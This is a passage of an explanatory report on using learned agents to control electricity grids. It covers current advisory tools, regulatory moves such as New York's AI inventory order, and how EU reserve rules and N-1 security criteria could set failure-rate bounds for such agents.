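Control-room advice tools are also being developed without learned controllers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers an assistant that answers plain-English questions about alarms and the state of the network. TenneT's GridOptions goes further by recommending remedies, but it uses optimisation instead of a learned agent. RTE has supported learned agents more than any other operator discussed here, through Grid2Op, the competitions and the AI4REALNET tests. This work is all research and evaluation, and none of it involves an agent that switches parts of the French grid without approval.

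US government programmes cover both tools that advise grid operators and agents that control the grid. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds tools that support operators in real time. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) mentions HADREC, a project that uses deep reinforcement learning for emergency control. Human approval is hardest to require in emergency control, because some actions have to follow a fault within seconds. Protective relays already act that fast without human approval, but they follow fixed settings that engineers can test one by one.

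On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit an inventory of all their AI uses within 60 days, as Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports. This first step collects descriptions, policies and procedures but does not test the systems, although the news coverage calls it an audit. The Commission's definition of AI includes systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so it would cover a learned grid agent. The coverage mentions much more modest uses, such as predicting outages, analysing drone images of vegetation and improving customer service. The regulators list "functional brittleness" among the risks and plan to compare the utilities' procedures with common governance frameworks.

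A good record in forecasting is weak evidence for letting an agent control the grid. An operator can compare a load forecast with the actual load an hour later, whatever the control room did, but after a switching action nobody can observe how the grid would have responded to a different one. A forecast also passes through an optimiser or a person before it affects the grid, while an agent's error can take effect immediately.

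### Tolerated failure rates and fixed security rules

Grid operators already accept some risks at a stated rate. Under the EU's guideline on transmission system operation, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, the reserves that restore frequency must cover imbalances at least 99% of the time. For the fastest reserves, operators in continental Europe may use a calculation that aims to limit shortfalls to once every 20 years at most. That is once in 1,043 weeks, almost the same as the target at the start of this section. Operators calculate this rate from data on load, generation and outages instead of waiting 57 years to confirm it.

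Even N-1 security depends on a judgement about probability, because it covers only credible faults and, under the guideline, operators classify faults partly by their likelihood. A fixed list can also treat very different risks alike. Losing a line in calm weather and losing the same line in an ice storm each count as one contingency, though the second may be a thousand times more likely. On this view, a bound on an agent's failure rate only makes explicit a kind of risk that operators have always accepted.

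The opposing argument is that N-1 security is a condition on the present state of the grid, so an operator can't average it over many states. If one credible outage would overload a line now, the grid is insecure now, even if the last thousand states were secure. Tolerating even a small violation rate can permit many insecure states. On the 300-bus system with 268 credible outages, a rate of 0.1% would allow one dangerous outage at up to 27% of operating points. The EU guideline permits exceptions during switching and while operators prepare and carry out remedies. These exceptions end when the specific task is done, whereas a violation rate allows the agent to be wrong at any time, including in a storm.

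The deterministic view is stronger where a full N-1 check is fast enough to run on every action. The agent's error rate then mainly affects cost and workload. If the check rejects 5% of 288 daily proposals, the fallback handles about 14 a day.

The statistical view is stronger for risks that no single check covers. An action can pass the N-1 test and still lead to a layout from which the agent can't recover six hours later. The grid model may be wrong, or two faults may coincide. Fixed rules don't eliminate these risks either, and a company has to estimate them whether or not it uses a learned agent.

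The EU's rules for the fastest reserves already combine the two approaches. In continental Europe, these reserves must always cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, however unlikely it is. The once-in-20-years calculation can raise this requirement but not lower it. A grid company could similarly require every action of a learned agent to pass a full N-1 check, and also set a bound on the agent's weekly failures. The company would have to choose the weekly rate itself, because neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets one.
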